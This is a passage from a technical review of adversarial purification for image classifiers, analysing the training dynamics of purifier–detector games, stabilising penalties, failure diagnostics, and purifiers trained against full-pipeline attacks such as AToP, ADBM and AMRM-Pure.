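$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With η = 0.1, every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01. Starting from (1, 1), the distance grows from 1.41 to about 2.33 (1.41 × 1.01⁵⁰) in 100 steps. The players always move at right angles to the line that joins them to the solution, so they circle it, and each straight step ends on a slightly larger circle. Smaller steps only slow this growth. Covering the same path in 1,000 steps with η = 0.01 still increases the distance to 1.49.

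Suppose instead that the players alternate, so that y responds to the new x:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$$

Now the quantity x² − ηxy + y² never changes. To see this, write x′ and y′ for the new values and use y′ − ηx′ = y, then x′ + ηy = x:

$$x'^2 - \eta x'y' + y'^2 = x'^2 + y'y = x'(x' + \eta y) + y^2 = x'x + y^2 = x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$$

From (1, 1) it stays at 1.9, which keeps the distance between 1.35 and 1.41. The players go round an ellipse about once every 63 steps and never get permanently closer.

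The extragradient method makes each player look ahead. Both take a trial step, read the slopes there, then return and make the real step with those slopes:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(y_t + \eta x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \eta y_t)$$

Each new value is (1 − η²) times the old one, plus or minus η times the other player's old value. The cross terms cancel again, so the squared distance is multiplied by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

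| Steps | Factor on the squared distance | Distance after 100 steps of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous | 1.01 | 2.33 |
| Alternating | no lasting growth or decline | between 1.35 and 1.41 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.86 |

The comparison comes from Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. They also showed that the average of all the alternating positions approaches the solution, although the positions themselves keep circling. Averaging does not work for simultaneous steps, because they grow too fast. When they applied averaging and look-ahead steps to real GANs, two standard scores for generated CIFAR-10 images improved by 4–6% over an earlier method. The look-ahead needs two gradients per update, though one variant reuses the previous gradient.

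Practitioners mostly use alternating updates, as *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes, and APE-GAN and NRP do too. In the xy game, alternating keeps the iterates from diverging but doesn't bring them to the solution.

### Why a detector pushes past the target

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed the same fault in a minimal GAN. The real data are a single point at 0, the generator produces a single point at θ, and the detector's raw score for a point is ψ times its position. Near the solution, the objective is ½θψ plus a constant, the same form as in the xy game.

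While the generated point lies to one side of 0, the detector develops a slope that pushes the point towards 0. That slope is steepest when the point reaches 0, so the point overshoots, and the slope has to reverse before it can push the point back. Similarly, a purifier that has just learned to restore clean images would still receive a gradient to change them. Mescheder and colleagues trace the problem to data that fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs. Photographs probably fit that description, since randomly chosen pixel values almost never look like a photograph.

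A purifier has an advantage over an image generator here, because its pixel loss also pulls it towards the solution. In the xy game, give the x player an extra loss of cx²/2 and weight the contest with y by w:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(w y_t + c x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

If c² is below 4w, the players circle, and the squared distance changes on average by a factor of 1 − ηc + η²w per step. The game therefore settles whenever c is larger than ηw. With c = w = 1 and simultaneous updates at a step size η of 0.1, the distance falls from 1.41 to about 0.01 in 100 steps. When w is cut to 0.005, the adversarial weight in NRP, the circling disappears. After 100 steps, x is about −0.01 and y is still 1.9, so the purifier has nearly settled but the detector is far from settled.

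### Five failures and their signs

| Failure | Signs in the logs |
| --- | --- |
| The detector wins early | Detector accuracy near 100% and loss near 0 soon after the start; the adversarial loss gives the purifier almost no gradient, or one that jumps from batch to batch |
| The detector is stuck at 0.5 | Detector loss flat at about 1.39 (0.69 with a relativistic loss), although a newly trained detector separates the images easily |
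| The losses oscillate | Both losses rise and fall in turn, and so does accuracy on purified images; gradients grow if the swings are widening |
| The purifier invents texture | Adversarial loss falls while pixel and perceptual losses on held-out images rise; clean images come back altered |
| The purifier merely blurs | Pixel loss low and flat, adversarial loss high; purified images have less fine detail than their originals, and clean accuracy drops |

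Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed how easily a detector wins. They trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new detector from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator with 25 epochs of training, whose pictures were remarkably good. They also proved that if a detector is within ε of a perfect one, in both its output and its slope, the gradient of the original loss log(1 − D) is smaller than

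$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where M measures how strongly the generated image depends on the generator's weights. As the detector improves, the bound goes to zero. Using −log D instead eases this, but *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, notes that it also makes training less stable and more prone to oscillate.

Part of the argument depends on a generator that turns a short list of random numbers into a large image, so its outputs can fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images. A purifier's input is as large as its output, but the conclusion probably still holds because a fixed attack applied to a thin slice of images gives another thin slice. The experiments do not cover this case.

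If the detector becomes too accurate early in training, the purifier still learns from the pixel loss, whereas a generator might stop learning. The purifier then trains as though it had no detector, and training on pixel loss alone usually produces blurred images. The detector's early success can therefore cause blurring, and it shows in the detector's log before the blur shows in the images.

An output of 0.5 is harder to interpret, since it is also the sign of success. Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment can be used as a test, by freezing the purifier and training a new detector on its outputs. If the new detector quickly does better, the old one was too weak or had stopped learning, like the FaceGuard detector that stayed at 50% against a generator trained to fool it. Logging the scores of clean and purified images separately also helps, because ordinary GAN training raises the score of generated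 images without lowering that of real ones, as Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) notes in *The relativistic discriminator*. Both scores can end up near 1 rather than 0.5, which means that the generator has overtaken the current detector.

Invented texture can come from the network's layers as well as from the adversarial loss. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) warn in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that transposed convolution, a common way to enlarge feature grids inside a network, can leave a checkerboard pattern. Shen and colleagues used such layers in APE-GAN. If the pattern remains when the adversarial loss has zero weight, the layers are the more likely cause, and replacing them with ordinary interpolation avoids it.

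Losses alone give limited information about a training run. *AdvSynGNN* (2026), which trains a network to make attacks on graph data, also tracks the variety of the attacks and the gradient sizes in the last convolutional block of both networks. *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021) adds each layer's spectral norm, which is the most that the layer can stretch any input. Exploding norms have occurred alongside detectors memorising their training images, and sharply falling norms alongside generators producing only a few kinds of image.

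### When the attacks change as well

In APE-GAN the attacked images stay the same throughout training. If the program instead computes each attack through the current purifier, every purifier update changes the next attacks as well as the purified images, and the detector has to adapt to both. A rising loss also becomes harder to interpret, because it may come from a worse purifier or a stronger attack. Measuring the loss on a stored set of attacked images, never used in training, helps distinguish the two causes. If that loss is steady while the training loss rises, the attack has become stronger.

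Training attacks can also be too easy to resist if they miss high-loss points within the perturbation budget. FGSM takes a single step to the edge of the budget. Suppose that, along the attack's direction, the classification loss is 0.1 for the unaltered image, 3 at half the budget and 0.1 again at the full budget. FGSM tests only the last point, so the purifier appears robust. PGD, with steps of a quarter of the budget, reaches the high-loss region and changes the label. Training on FGSM alone rewards the network for creating such peaks, because the training loss excludes points inside the budget's edge. High accuracy under FGSM and a collapse under PGD indicate this problem, so a run that trains on a single-step attack should log accuracy under both.

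Deb and colleagues trained a network to tell real faces from FGSM attacks and found that it failed to detect PGD attacks. The experiment shows that single-step attacks are easy to overfit, but it does not test this particular mechanism, because the network was a detector and the attacks did not pass through a purifier.

Training on attacks that use the correct label can also cause label leakage. The direction of the perturbation depends on the label, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Naseer and colleagues give this as a reason for generating their training attacks without labels. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a warning sign of label leakage.

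### Losses that keep the detector useful

Most of the evidence for the general remedies comes from networks that generate images from random noise. Purifiers start much closer to their target and have a correct original for every input. A remedy that stabilizes the training of image generators may well stabilize a purifier's training too, but those experiments did not measure whether it makes the purifier harder to attack.

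NRP's relativistic loss also has a counterpart for the detector, with the two raw scores in the opposite order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = -\log\sigma\big(D(x) - D(P(x_{\text{adv}}))\big)$$

Under the standard loss, a detector that is already confident about the clean images gets almost no gradient from them and learns almost entirely from the purified ones. The relativistic loss always gives both images in a pair the same weight. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that it produced plausible 256-by-256 pictures from only 2,011 training images, where the standard loss failed.

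The relativistic loss doesn't stop the circling. In the one-point GAN, the real point's score is 0, so the difference of scores is still θψ. Huang and colleagues proved that training with this loss does not always converge without a further penalty. The most direct evidence for the loss in purification is Naseer and colleagues' comparison, in which the plain loss gave a less robust purifier.

Wasserstein losses leave out the logarithms. The detector raises D(x) − D(P(x_adv)) as far as a limit on its slope allows, which keeps its gradient from vanishing as it improves. The first version imposed the limit by clipping every weight to a small range. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes the difficulty: a wide range makes training slow, and a narrow one makes gradients vanish. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced clipping with a gradient penalty:

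$$10\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla D(\hat{x})\rVert_2 - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

where x̂ is a random mixture of a real and a generated image. They trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small ImageNet pictures. At a middling quality threshold, 147 succeeded only with the new method, 42 succeeded with both it and the standard GAN, 11 failed with both, and none succeeded only with the standard GAN. They chose the range of designs to show a regime where their method works, so the margin is no guide to an average project.

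Mescheder and colleagues found that neither Wasserstein version settles in the one-point game with a fixed number of detector updates per round. The penalty pulls the detector's slope towards 1 even when the generator has reached the solution, so the detector keeps moving the generator. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposes penalising only slopes above 1 and finds that this makes training less sensitive to the penalty's weight. But the slope is below 1 near the solution of the xy game, so this penalty has no effect there.

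### Penalties that flatten the detector

The remedy that follows from the analysis is to pull the detector's slope towards zero:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{adv}}}\big[\lVert\nabla D(P(x_{\text{adv}}))\rVert^2\big]$$

R₁ applies to clean images and R₂ to purified ones. In the xy game, the y player's step becomes η(x − γy), and each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − ηγ + η² on average. With γ = 1 and simultaneous steps of 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.01 in 100 steps. This damps the other player in the same way that the pixel loss damped the purifier.

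Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty makes a general GAN converge if it starts close enough to the solution. In their image tests, GANs trained without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of picture, while R₁ kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on face images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Huang and colleagues found that R₁ was not always enough. They used test images that each combined three digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many of these the generator produced.

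| Loss | Combinations produced |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, R₁ only | training diverged |
| Relativistic, R₁ only | training diverged |
| Standard, R₁ and R₂ | 693 |
| Relativistic, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 |

The relativistic runs with R₁ alone failed at every γ tried from 0.1 to 100. In each failure the detector's gradient on generated images exploded, so that gradient is worth logging. Huang and colleagues explain that early in training the generated images are far from the real ones, where a penalty on real images has little effect. This may be less of a problem for a purifier that already returns something close to its input, but using both penalties is safer. The gain from 693 to 1,000 matters less for purification, because the pixel loss ties each output to its own original.

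Later papers have reused this combination outside ordinary image generation. *GAS* (2025) uses it to train a faster sampler for diffusion models. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses it for a network that predicts future states from a state and an action, and lowers the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. Neither is a purifier, but both suggest that the method works reasonably well for other tasks.

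Newer theory extends this account but doesn't settle it. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) pulls the generator towards a running average of its own past weights and proves that any positive pull makes the one-point game converge near its solution. A purifier could easily adopt this method. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) derives exact training paths, but only for a linear generator and a quadratic detector, and presents the model as a way to isolate mechanisms rather than a copy of real training.

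### Spectral normalisation, and a detector made too smooth

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, limit the slope through the weights instead of through a penalty. They divide each layer's weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ(W):

$$W_{\text{SN}} = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)}, \qquad \sigma(W) = \max_{h \neq 0}\frac{\lVert Wh\rVert_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

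No layer can then stretch its input, and with the usual activation functions neither can the whole detector. Computing σ(W) exactly at every update would be slow, so the program keeps an estimate of the direction that W stretches most and improves it with one multiplication per update. This takes less computation than a gradient penalty, which needs another full forward and backward pass. The limit also holds for all inputs, whereas a penalty acts only near the current images and can become less effective when these change quickly. Miyato and colleagues found that high learning rates destabilised training with the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues but did not easily destabilise training with their own method. Their method also generated images as good as or better than those of earlier methods.

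Limiting a detector's slope also limits how strongly it can respond to the small errors a purifier leaves, a drawback that is not apparent in image generation. Suppose purification leaves an error of one brightness step in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that error has a length of 0.22. A detector whose slope is at most 1 can separate the purified image from its original by at most 0.22 in raw score, so a relativistic detector's output cannot rise above 0.55, however regular the leftover pattern is. The output would look stuck at 0.5 because of the slope limit. Miyato and colleagues describe a variant in which each layer also learns a scale factor, which would relax the limit.

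Mescheder and colleagues proved that adding random noise to every image before it reaches the detector also stabilises the one-point game. The same concern applies here, because in purification, noise strong enough to steady the detector could hide the traces it is meant to find.

### Learning rates and other settings

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the two networks separate learning rates, usually with the higher one for the detector, so that it could adapt before the generator changed again. Their proof that training converges requires both rates to shrink over time, the generator's faster than the detector's, and the detector to reach an optimum for any fixed generator. It also requires smooth gradients, which excludes networks with ReLU, a very common activation function. In their experiments, separate rates improved results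 on several image datasets and one text dataset.

The xy game fails the best-response condition. With learning rates a and b, the growth factor for simultaneous steps depends on 1 + ab, which exceeds 1 whatever the ratio of a to b. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that separate learning rates do not help in the one-point game.

Published purifiers balance the two networks' training differently. Naseer and colleagues used equal learning rates, while Shen and colleagues favoured the purifier by updating it twice per round because their detector learned too fast. These choices need not contradict Heusel and colleagues. A fast detector is useful only while its loss still gives a good gradient, and Shen and colleagues' APE-GAN had neither a gradient penalty nor a limit on the detector's slope.

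Other settings matter as much as the learning rates. Huang and colleagues report that momentum, high learning rates and normalisation layers often cause failures. Momentum carries part of each update into the next. Batch normalisation, a common normalisation layer, makes the score of one image depend on the others in its batch, which conflicts with penalties computed image by image. Heusel and colleagues argue instead that momentum helps a generator escape from producing only a few kinds of image. A purifier with a pixel loss is unlikely to have that problem, so switching momentum off, at least in the detector, seems the better first try. NRP's detector uses batch normalisation with a relativistic loss, a combination Huang and colleagues advise against. It may have trained anyway because the weight on its adversarial loss is so small.

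### Giving the detector less to do

A small adversarial weight steadied the xy game, but only because the pixel loss and the detector pushed x toward the same solution. Suppose instead that the pixel loss is lowest at x = 0.1, perhaps a slightly blurred image, while the detector pushes x toward 0. With c = 1 and w = 0.005, the two forces balance at x = 0 only if the detector's slope y reaches 20. If a slope limit holds y at 1, the purifier stops at 0.095. Combining a very small weight with a strict slope limit can therefore leave the detector with almost no effect. When this happens, the adversarial loss stays high while every other curve looks healthy.

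In reconstruction pretraining, the purifier trains on pixel or perceptual loss before the detector is added. This fits the convergence proofs for R₁ and R₂, which assume a start near the solution. AToP, covered in the next section, also begins with a pretrained purifier. But the argument that pretraining steadies an unstable detector is theoretical, and no controlled comparison on a purifier supports it here. Pretraining also doesn't keep the detector from separating purified images from clean ones too easily early on. In Arjovsky and Bottou's experiments, new detectors could tell even a well-trained generator's outputs from real data within a few dozen updates. A sensible schedule would start the adversarial weight at zero and raise it slowly once the detector has had some training.

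The last resort is to remove the detector. *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) does this for image generation. It writes the generator's gradient as a direction towards the real data multiplied by a weight that depends on the detector's confidence. That weight can vanish or vary unpredictably, so the method keeps the direction, sets the weight to 1 and needs no detector. Removing the detector is simpler for a purifier, because every attacked training image comes with its clean original. Liao's purifier worked against oblivious attacks with a perceptual loss alone, and removing the detector from Zhou and Wang's system reduced accuracy only slightly. A detector is worth training only if it improves robust accuracy by more than the variation between repeated runs.

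### Checks for a failing run

The order below puts cheap tests first and changes one moving part at a time.

1. Set the adversarial weight to zero and train on stored attacks. If the purifier still fails, the fault lies in the data, the network or the other losses. Look at the purified pictures for checkerboards.
2. Check the signs of the losses. The printed formulas for both APE-GAN and FaceGuard contain sign errors.
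3. Turn the detector back on, with the attacks still fixed, and log its scores for clean and purified images separately. If they separate at once, lower its learning rate or update it less often. If both sit at 0.5, freeze the purifier and train a new detector.
4. Remove batch normalisation and momentum from the detector, and make sure the two networks take turns.
5. If the losses still swing, add R₁ and R₂ with a relativistic loss. Raise γ until the swings die down, but stop if the detector can no longer see errors of a few brightness steps.
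6. Adjust the adversarial weight. Raise it if the images are blurred and the detector still gives a steady gradient. Lower it if held-out pixel and perceptual losses rise while the adversarial loss falls.
7. Only then let the attacks change during training. Start with a small budget, and measure accuracy under PGD as well as under the training attack.
8. Compare the result with the run from step 1, using several random seeds and the same attack on the full pipeline. Keep the detector only if it wins.

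## Training against attacks on the purifier and classifier together

Most of the purifiers described so far learned from attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows the purifier computes the perturbation through both networks to produce an image that gets past that particular purifier. A training set of images attacked in advance cannot include this image, because it depends on the purifier's final weights.

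In the one-number example, clean cats are at −1, and the classifier labels inputs above about −0.77 as dogs. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 who ignores the purifier always moves cats to −0.7, so the purifier sees cats only at −1 and −0.7 during training. Suppose it learns to return −1 for both, but happens to return −0.6 for an input of −0.85. Its training loss is zero. But an attacker who accounts for the purifier can try any input from −1.3 to −0.7 and will find −0.85, which the purifier turns into −0.6 and the classifier labels as a dog.

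Results from real networks are consistent with this. In *FlowPure*, a purifier trained on known attacks did better than earlier purifiers when the attacker was unaware of it, and it did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. When attackers had full knowledge of the system, the version that beat earlier purifiers was instead trained on random noise.

The obvious remedy is to attack the current purifier during training. For each batch, the program computes

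$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(C(P_\varphi(x+\delta)), y\big), \qquad \varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \eta\,\nabla_\varphi L\big(C(P_\varphi(x+\delta^*)), y\big)$$

The left-hand formula is the full-pipeline attack. The right-hand formula is the update that lowers the same loss by changing the purifier's weights φ, with learning rate η. Both gradients pass back through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. In the example, the search finds the input −0.85, the update moves the purifier's output for that input towards −1, and the next search looks for the input that now has the highest loss.

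### One autoencoder for three classifiers

In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) trained purifiers with this objective, intending them for people who use a classifier that somebody else built. They cite a count in which 2,200 of 16,167 machine-learning projects on GitHub reused at least one of five well-known networks.

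Their CIFAR-10 purifier is a U-Net, the same type of network as Liao's. It trains with three ordinary classifiers: a ResNet, a VGG-19 and a small network with four convolutional layers. Every so often the program picks one of the three at random, attacks the purifier and that classifier together with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and updates the purifier. Switching classifiers is meant to stop the purifier from learning corrections that work for only one of them.

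The table compares this with retraining each classifier separately on attacked images (accuracy in percent). The robust figures come from a 20-step PGD attack on the full pipeline with ten random starts.

| Classifier | Retrained: clean | Retrained: robust | With purifier: clean | With purifier: robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 81.49 | 45.89 | 80.06 | 45.34 |
| VGG-19 | 71.95 | 39.73 | 78.22 | 42.94 |
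| Small network | 69.48 | 36.40 | 79.60 | 45.16 |

One purifier did about as well as adversarial training on the ResNet and clearly better on the other two networks. The paper's introduction reports average gains of 8.20 points in clean accuracy and 6.17 in robust accuracy, but the averages over all three networks are 4.99 and 3.81. The 8.20 figure matches the average without the ResNet.

I think much of the gain comes from added size. Robust accuracy with the purifier is nearly the same for all three classifiers, which suggests that the purifier provides most of the robustness. The small network has few weights for learning robustness, and the purifier adds the weights of an entire U-Net. Retrained classifiers as large as the purifier and classifier combined would have made a fairer comparison.

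Vaishnavi and colleagues also checked the result without an attack. Some defences score well only because they spoil the gradients an attack needs, and earlier research had found that these defences do little against ordinary image damage such as random noise. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, the purifier did about as well as adversarial training for the ResNet and better for the weaker classifiers. This makes spoiled gradients a less likely explanation for the result, but doesn't rule them out.

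The next test paired the purifier with a classifier that had not been used in training. At first the purifier failed badly because, trained on the classification loss alone, it had turned its inputs into pictures that no person could recognise. Adding a pixel loss made the outputs recognisable again. The table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with an attack budget of 0.2 of the brightness range.

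| Purifier's training loss | Familiar classifier: clean | Familiar: PGD | Unfamiliar classifier: clean | Unfamiliar: PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification loss under attack | 87.59 | 68.29 | 33.60 | 22.54 |
| Pixel loss | 89.26 | 21.87 | 88.38 | 28.71 |
| Both | 87.40 | 63.98 | 74.44 | 49.67 |

When trained with the classification loss alone, the purifier made even clean images hard for the unfamiliar classifier to recognize. Training with the pixel loss alone avoided this but removed too little of the attack. Combining the two losses lowered accuracy on the familiar classifier by about four points but more than doubled robust accuracy on the unfamiliar one. Retraining the unfamiliar classifier on attacked images gave higher robust accuracy than the purifier, at 61.28%. On the MNIST digits, the purifier did better, with 85.33% compared to 71.76% for retraining.

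On CIFAR-10, the purifier protected the classifier it had trained with about as well as before but gave other classifiers no robustness. Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute this failure to the dataset's more complex images and report no figures for it.

### When a purifier weakens a robust classifier

Those three classifiers had no robustness to lose, but a purifier can reduce the robustness of a classifier already trained on attacked images. Researchers in 2021 called this the robustness degradation effect. They found that when the attacker had access to the whole pipeline, it occurred with APE-GAN-type purifiers, feature-guided purifiers like Liao's, and NRP.

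The purifier can lower robust accuracy even though the classifier is unchanged, because the classifier withstands only a limited range of changes. If it can withstand 8/255 per pixel, and the purifier doubles some perturbation of that size, then an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can deliver 16/255 to the classifier. In the researchers' measurements, the average L1 distance (the sum of absolute pixel differences) between attacked images and their originals rose from 7.51 before purification to 18.68 after it, a factor of about 2.5. Distance alone doesn't prove harm, because smoothing also changes many pixels and may not change the label. Together with the drop in robust accuracy, though, the increase suggests that the purifier was enlarging the perturbations.

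They traced the effect to two causes. First, the training attacks were fixed in advance and did not depend on the purifier. Replacing them with attacks on the full pipeline removed only some of the degradation. Second, the purifier's loss did not include the risk that an attack on the combined model would succeed.

Their remedy, joint adversarial training, changes both the attacks and the loss. It attacks the full pipeline and trains the purifier on a risk measured by the similarity of features. In outline:

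$$\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(F(x),\,F(P_\varphi(x+\delta))\big)\Big]$$

Here d is a distance between features, as in NRP. Unlike NRP's search, this one includes the purifier P, so it can target any weakness in P.

The effect also explains why testing a purifier with an undefended classifier can be misleading. The classifier's accuracy under attack starts at 0%, so almost any purifier looks like an improvement.

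### AToP: damage the image, then repair it

A purifier that trains against its own attacker may overfit to that one kind of attack, as adversarially trained classifiers do. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, tried to prevent this by damaging every image at random before the purifier sees it. They tested three kinds of damage:

- Masks hide a quarter of the image in small square patches, and the purifier fills them in. The visible pixels still carry the attack.
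- Noise and masks add strong random noise before hiding the patches. The noise is several times as large as the attack.
- Four masks in turn hide a different quarter of the noisy image each time. The result keeps only the filled-in pixels, so no pixel comes straight from the input.

For the main results they used noise and masks, with a purifier called DeepFill, a GAN that had already learned to fill holes in pictures. They then fine-tuned it with the classifier's weights fixed. Writing t for the random damage and x′ = x + δ for the attacked image, the loss is

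$$\mathcal{L} = D(x') - D\big(P(t(x'))\big) + \big\lVert x' - P(t(x'))\big\rVert_1 + 0.1\,\max_{\delta} L\big(C(P(t(x'))), y\big)$$

averaged over the training images. The first two terms belong to the game with the detector D, the third is a pixel loss, and the last is the classification loss under attack.

As printed, the pixel loss compares the purified image with the *attacked* image x′, which also serves as the real image for the detector. The surrounding text describes restoring the original, so this could be a slip. But Lin and colleagues also write that the purifier may reproduce the perturbation as long as the label stays correct, which matches the formula. If the formula is what they intended, only the classification loss trains the purifier to remove the attack. They also noticed that the fine-tuned purifier adds information to the image that helps the classifier, much as Liao's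 did.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 59.57% to 72.85% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 90.62% accuracy on clean images. With a different purifier, based on an autoencoder, robust accuracy rose from 44.73% to 59.18%. The test used 512 images, so each figure is uncertain by about four points either way. The gain from fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2.2-point lead over the diffusion purifier DiffPure could be.

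AutoAttack itself is a bigger worry. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that purifiers look stronger under AutoAttack than under PGD that averages its gradients over the purifier's randomness, while adversarially trained classifiers show the opposite pattern. In a table from *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), one diffusion purifier scores 77.08% under AutoAttack but 49.22% under PGD. The same table lists AToP at 72.85% under AutoAttack and gives no PGD result for it.

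The ablations use a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, and attacks with the same budget (accuracy in percent).

| Damage | Fine-tuned | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masks | no | 93.36 | 16.60 | 0.00 |
| Masks | yes | 93.36 | 91.99 | 36.72 |
| Noise and masks | no | 84.18 | 55.08 | 70.90 |
| Noise and masks | yes | 90.04 | 89.84 | 84.57 |
| Four masks in turn | no | 75.98 | 67.97 | 70.70 |
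| Four masks in turn | yes | 80.02 | 70.90 | 72.07 |

Fine-tuning helped with every kind of damage. With noise and masks, it also recovered about six points of the clean accuracy lost to the damage. With masks alone, the fine-tuned purifier's accuracy was almost perfect under FGSM but only 36.72% under PGD. This gap is the usual sign of overfitting to a single-step attack, and Lin and colleagues did use FGSM for the fine-tuning. Adding noise seems to have prevented most of the overfitting, perhaps because the purifier never receives the same damaged image twice.

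However, the PGD figures are hard to trust. In the third row, PGD does less harm than FGSM, even though it takes twenty steps and FGSM takes one. In these tests, the attack crudely approximated the purifier's gradient by assuming that the purifier left each pixel unchanged, which can easily move the attack in the wrong direction. In another test, which limited PGD by the total squared change instead of the change per pixel, fine-tuning raised accuracy with noise and masks from 63.09% to only 68.75%.

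AToP's results on unfamiliar attacks look better than those of adversarial training. With a ResNet-50, AToP kept 56.4% accuracy under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, while a classifier trained on attacks with a per-pixel budget kept 4.8%. But DiffPure, which never trains on attacks, reached 55.0%, so AToP's advantage probably comes more from the random damage than from the fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include results for the purifier before fine-tuning, which would have answered this question.

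AToP also improved the robust accuracy of a classifier that had already been trained on attacked images, but lowered its clean accuracy. The gain in robustness is the opposite of the robustness degradation effect and is what one would hope for from a purifier trained on the full pipeline, though the same doubts about the attack apply.

### Fine-tuning diffusion models and masked autoencoders

Lin and colleagues first tried to fine-tune a diffusion model but gave up because it was too slow. Others continued with this approach. As in the basic objective, the method in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) alternates between searching for a harmful perturbation, with the diffusion model and classifier frozen, and updating the diffusion model on the result. This is difficult because diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, which adversarial perturbations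 don't match.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, changed what the diffusion model has to predict. Ordinary diffusion training mixes an image with random noise ϵ and teaches the network to estimate ϵ. ADBM adds a perturbation ϵₐ as well, and trains the network's estimate ϵ_θ to include a share of it:

$$\big\lVert \epsilon + w_t\,\epsilon_a - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big\rVert^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}$$

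The number ᾱₜ is close to 1 when there is little noise and falls as noise accumulates up to step T. Purification runs from step T back to 0. The training input x_t contains the full perturbation at step T and none at step 0, so the network learns to remove the attack gradually along with the noise. Training uses the classifier's loss to find the perturbation, but the diffusion model's target is the clean image. On CIFAR-10, this training improved robustness over DiffPure by 4.4 points on average.

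The most recent of these systems reports a larger gain. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, start from a network that hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the visible ones. They observed that an attack too small to see badly upsets this rebuilding, because the network begins to draw on distant, unrelated patches. Their purifier therefore changes the input in small steps that lower the rebuilding error:

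$$x \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(x - \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x))\big)$$

The procedure resembles Hwang and colleagues' correction but uses the reconstruction error instead of a detector's score. The stronger of its two versions uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that works with masked patches.

Fine-tuning first adds noise to the training images, attacks the purifier and classifier together, and stores the resulting images. It then adjusts the purifier to lower the classification loss on those images. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for the MaskDiT version under a 200-step PGD attack that averages 20 gradient samples per step. The attack budget is 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

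| Images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.57 | 62.13 |
| SVHN | 46.57 | 55.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.39 | 29.91 |
| ImageNet | 32.29 | 36.87 |

This test is much harder than the one in AToP's ablations because it uses the purifier's exact gradient. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 system scored 85.41% with an approximate gradient but only 62.13% with the exact one. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose slightly, from 92.03% to 93.11%.

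However, the CIFAR-10 gain depends heavily on the number of diffusion time steps. Dou and colleagues found that fine-tuning added 11.6 points with 25 steps, 6.5 with 30, 0.9 with 20, and nothing with 15. The purifier may work best with the number of steps used in fine-tuning. It is unclear whether they chose 25 steps using images outside the test set, which would make the 11.6-point gain more trustworthy. When the same network was used as an ordinary diffusion purifier, which adds noise and then removes it, fine-tuning added 4.6 points.

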